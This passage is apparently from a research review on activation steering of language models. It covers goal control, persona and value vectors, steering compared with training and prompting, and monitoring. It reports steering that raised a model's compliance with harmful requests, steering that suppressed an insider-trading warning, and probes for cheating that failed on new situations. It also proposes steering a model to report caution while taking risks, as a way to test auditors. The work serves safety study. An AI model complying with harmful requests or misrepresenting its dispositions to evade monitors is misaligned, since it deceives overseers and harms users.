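The answers to their questions about minds fit the simpler explanation quite well. On a scale from 0 to 10, steering raised the mind that models attributed to technology from 1.9 to 6.8, to natural things such as the ocean from 2.3 to 7.0, and to animals from 4.0 to 7.5. The score for humans, already 7.0, hardly moved. Steering left every category at about 7, whereas people gave technology only 1.9. Questions for which "no" expresses the belief would help distinguish belief from a tendency to agree. So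 would asking the steered models whether the same objects are durable, because a belief in minds shouldn't affect the answer. The study measured only answers, so it gives no evidence that the steered models would treat animals differently.

Side effects also vary by model. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, steering Mistral-7B toward positive emotions shifted its answers to a German voting questionnaire left, and steering it toward negative emotions shifted them right. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave fixed answers on 89% and 95% of the statements, respectively.

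### What control of a goal would require

To control a goal directly, a developer would need a steering vector that tracks the goal, changes what the model does as well as what it says, works across contexts, and determines what the model values. Some vectors meet some of these requirements.

The preference vector in Gemma tracks which tasks the model prefers, but a goal usually has more structure than a ranking. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as compositional, in that their meaning depends on how their parts fit together. For example, if the goal is to deliver a parcel to the red door before noon, adding a vector for "red" can make redness more prominent, but it can't specify that the door is red and the parcel isn't.

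A model may not represent a goal linearly even when the goal's content is simple, such as a location. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model moving through a grid towards a goal square, and found that the model nonlinearly encoded a rough map that included the goal's location. Adding three units of a "left" vector therefore probably wouldn't move the goal three squares to the left.

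The best evidence that steering changes actions comes from Gemma's choices between tasks, because it then did the task it picked. The risk-taking results show that we can't assume a vector built from descriptions of a trait will also change actions.

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering a model towards one of Schwartz's values lasts through a ten-turn conversation. A second model played a user who pushed for the same value or an opposing one. When the steering and the user pushed for opposing values, the side that matched the steered model's original bias usually prevailed. Effects that looked successful early in the conversation often faded or reversed.

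Models reverted less over a conversation with activation steering than with prompting. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the intervention pushed the model towards security over self-direction, and the user also favoured security. With a system prompt, the model drifted back towards self-direction by 1.25 standardised units between the first turn and the last, while with a steering vector it moved 0.48 further towards security. Steering in some directions also made the conversation less coherent. Liscio and colleagues measured alignment with a linear probe, so a stable score doesn't guarantee that the model's advice or actions were stable.

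### Standards and content

The requirement that a direction fix what is valued is the hardest to meet, and evaluative directions seem particularly ill-suited to it. Suppose a model rates each task x by

u(x) = w₁ · cruelty(x) + w₂ · helpfulness(x)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are its standards. For the default assistant they are −2 and 1, and for the villain Damien Kross they are 2 and −1. One task is a cruel prank, with cruelty 1 and helpfulness 0, and the other is tutoring, with cruelty 0 and helpfulness 1. An evaluative direction carries the total u(x), so adding a vector along it raises the total and leaves the weights alone. These are the ratings before and after adding 3:

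| Persona | Prank | Tutoring | Prank, 3 added | Tutoring, 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Kross | 2 | −1 | 5 | 2 |

The assistant still prefers tutoring and Kross still prefers the prank, but their behaviour may change. If a model does any task it rates above zero, the assistant now agrees to the prank. If the model also puts more effort into tasks it rates more highly, Kross now works harder at the prank.

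Gemma behaved similarly. When Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to every token, the default assistant's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. Yet, as described earlier, the vector did not make the assistant sound more evil, although it did have that effect on Kross. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the direction encodes "a valenced stance, not fixed content".

The model above is too simple in at least one respect, since adding a constant to every rating wouldn't make the assistant dismiss work as beneath it. But the main point doesn't depend on the details. A variable that measures how good things are by the current standards is an output of those standards, so changing it can alter behaviour but doesn't normally change the standards themselves.

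Perhaps a developer could steer the standards. A persona vector might do this, since switching from the assistant to Kross changes both weights at once. But it would select from the characters the model has learned, which may not include one with exactly the desired goals. Steering is also rather poor at producing specific characters. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the results out of 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1.

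A vector for a single value, such as security, is another candidate for controlling a model's goals. It might make the model give security more weight, which would be a real change of standards, or it might only make the model see security as at stake in every situation. Measuring trade-offs could distinguish these effects. A model whose standards have changed should give up more of other things for the same gain in security, even when the prompt states exactly how large the gain is.

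### Steering particular options

A good reply to the argument about standards is that a developer doesn't have to raise every rating at once. Adding 4 to Kross's rating of tutoring and subtracting 4 from the rating of the prank changes them to 3 and −2, so Kross now prefers tutoring. This kind of steering controlled Gemma's choices, even under the Kross prompt.

Steering also works on details inside a long document. In one of Gilg and colleagues' scenarios, a finance chief makes a routine request for an email, but the email would tip off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Steering the words that describe the tip suppressed the warning the model would otherwise have given. In harmless versions of such scenarios, the unsteered model never raised an ethical concern. Negative steering on the corresponding words made it raise one in 49% of runs, compared with 2% when the researchers steered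 a neutral passage of similar length. A developer can therefore change how the model acts by attaching value to particular content.

However, someone must first label which words get the positive push and which get the negative one. These labels set the goal, and the vector pushes the model towards it. Labelling is easy for two tasks on a list but much harder for an agent that makes its own plans, because its options don't exist until it writes them, and a plan that looks harmless at the first step may be harmful by the tenth.

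A classifier could do the labelling automatically, but its mistakes, including those on unfamiliar or disguised cases, would then affect the model's effective goals. A developer could also use a classifier this reliable to block bad actions or to provide a reward in training. Steering individual options therefore seems most useful for narrow rules about things that are easy to recognise, such as an aversion to switching off a log, and developers would still have to specify any broad goal.

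### Steering, training and prompting

A steering vector can take minutes to build, and a developer can remove it as easily as add it. A researcher can therefore test an idea about a model's preferences, see what goes wrong and try again the same day. Fine-tuning takes longer and is harder to undo.

In return, training offers a better chance of changing the standards. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen to prefer a word, and the copies then chose it without anyone labelling the options each time. Training may also tie words to actions more closely than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models fine-tuned on risky choices then described themselves as risk-seeking. In the steering experiments, vectors built from a model's own choices barely affected how it described itself.

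Training also has side effects. Kim and colleagues argue that safety training makes models attribute too little mind to animals. When they removed the refusal direction, the mind-attribution score for animals rose from 4.0 to 5.6, compared with a human average of 6.3. This is only indirect evidence, because removing one direction isn't the same as undoing the training. But a developer would have to check a trained model for unintended changes as carefully as a steered one, and changes from training would be harder to reverse.

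Prompting requires no more resources than steering and conveys content much better. A prompt can include a deadline, an exception or an order of priorities, none of which a single vector expresses. Prompting also degraded answers less in Bas and Novak's tests. Prompted answers scored about 80 out of 100 for relevance and steered ones 44, although the steering average probably includes strengths that no one would use in practice.

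For simple traits, the comparison between steering and prompting is closer. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that its best method, which steers at all layers and adapts the strength to each activation, expressed traits better than prompting did in all three models tested. The effects of prompting also faded faster than those of steering in the paper's long conversations. It would be reasonable to use prompts for the content of a task, training for standards that should last, and steering for adjusting dispositions and for experiments.

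### What remains for monitoring

A direction that fails to control a model may still be useful for monitoring it, since readout tends to generalise better than control. But an evaluative direction follows the current persona's standards, so a monitor that treated high scores as a sign of safety would classify Kross's cruellest behaviour as safe.

Pairing the preference vector with a harm direction should work better. The harm direction would indicate whether a request is harmful, and the preference vector whether the model favours it. A high score on both would be concerning, because the model appears to represent the request as harmful and still favour it. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the villain's preference for harmful tasks appeared only as a less negative score, so a monitor for that model would have to look for changes from the assistant's usual scores instead of waiting for a positive one.

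Such monitors need testing on new situations. In the cheating experiment on Gemma-2-2B, probes separated cheating from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the test replies came from the same scenarios and steering settings as the training data. Performance fell almost to chance when the test replies came from a combination of scenario and setting that was absent from the training data. The probes had apparently learned to recognise the situation rather than the cheating. In five of six tests, subtracting probe directions during generation changed the cheating rate by no more than 10 points, so even a probe that detects cheating may not provide a way to stop it.

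Asking the model about itself is a poor way to learn how it will act, since Kocielnik and colleagues easily separated its self-description from how it played. However, their combined vectors could be useful for testing audits. An evaluator could steer a model to report caution while taking more risks, give it to an auditing team without mentioning the steering, and see whether the team notices.
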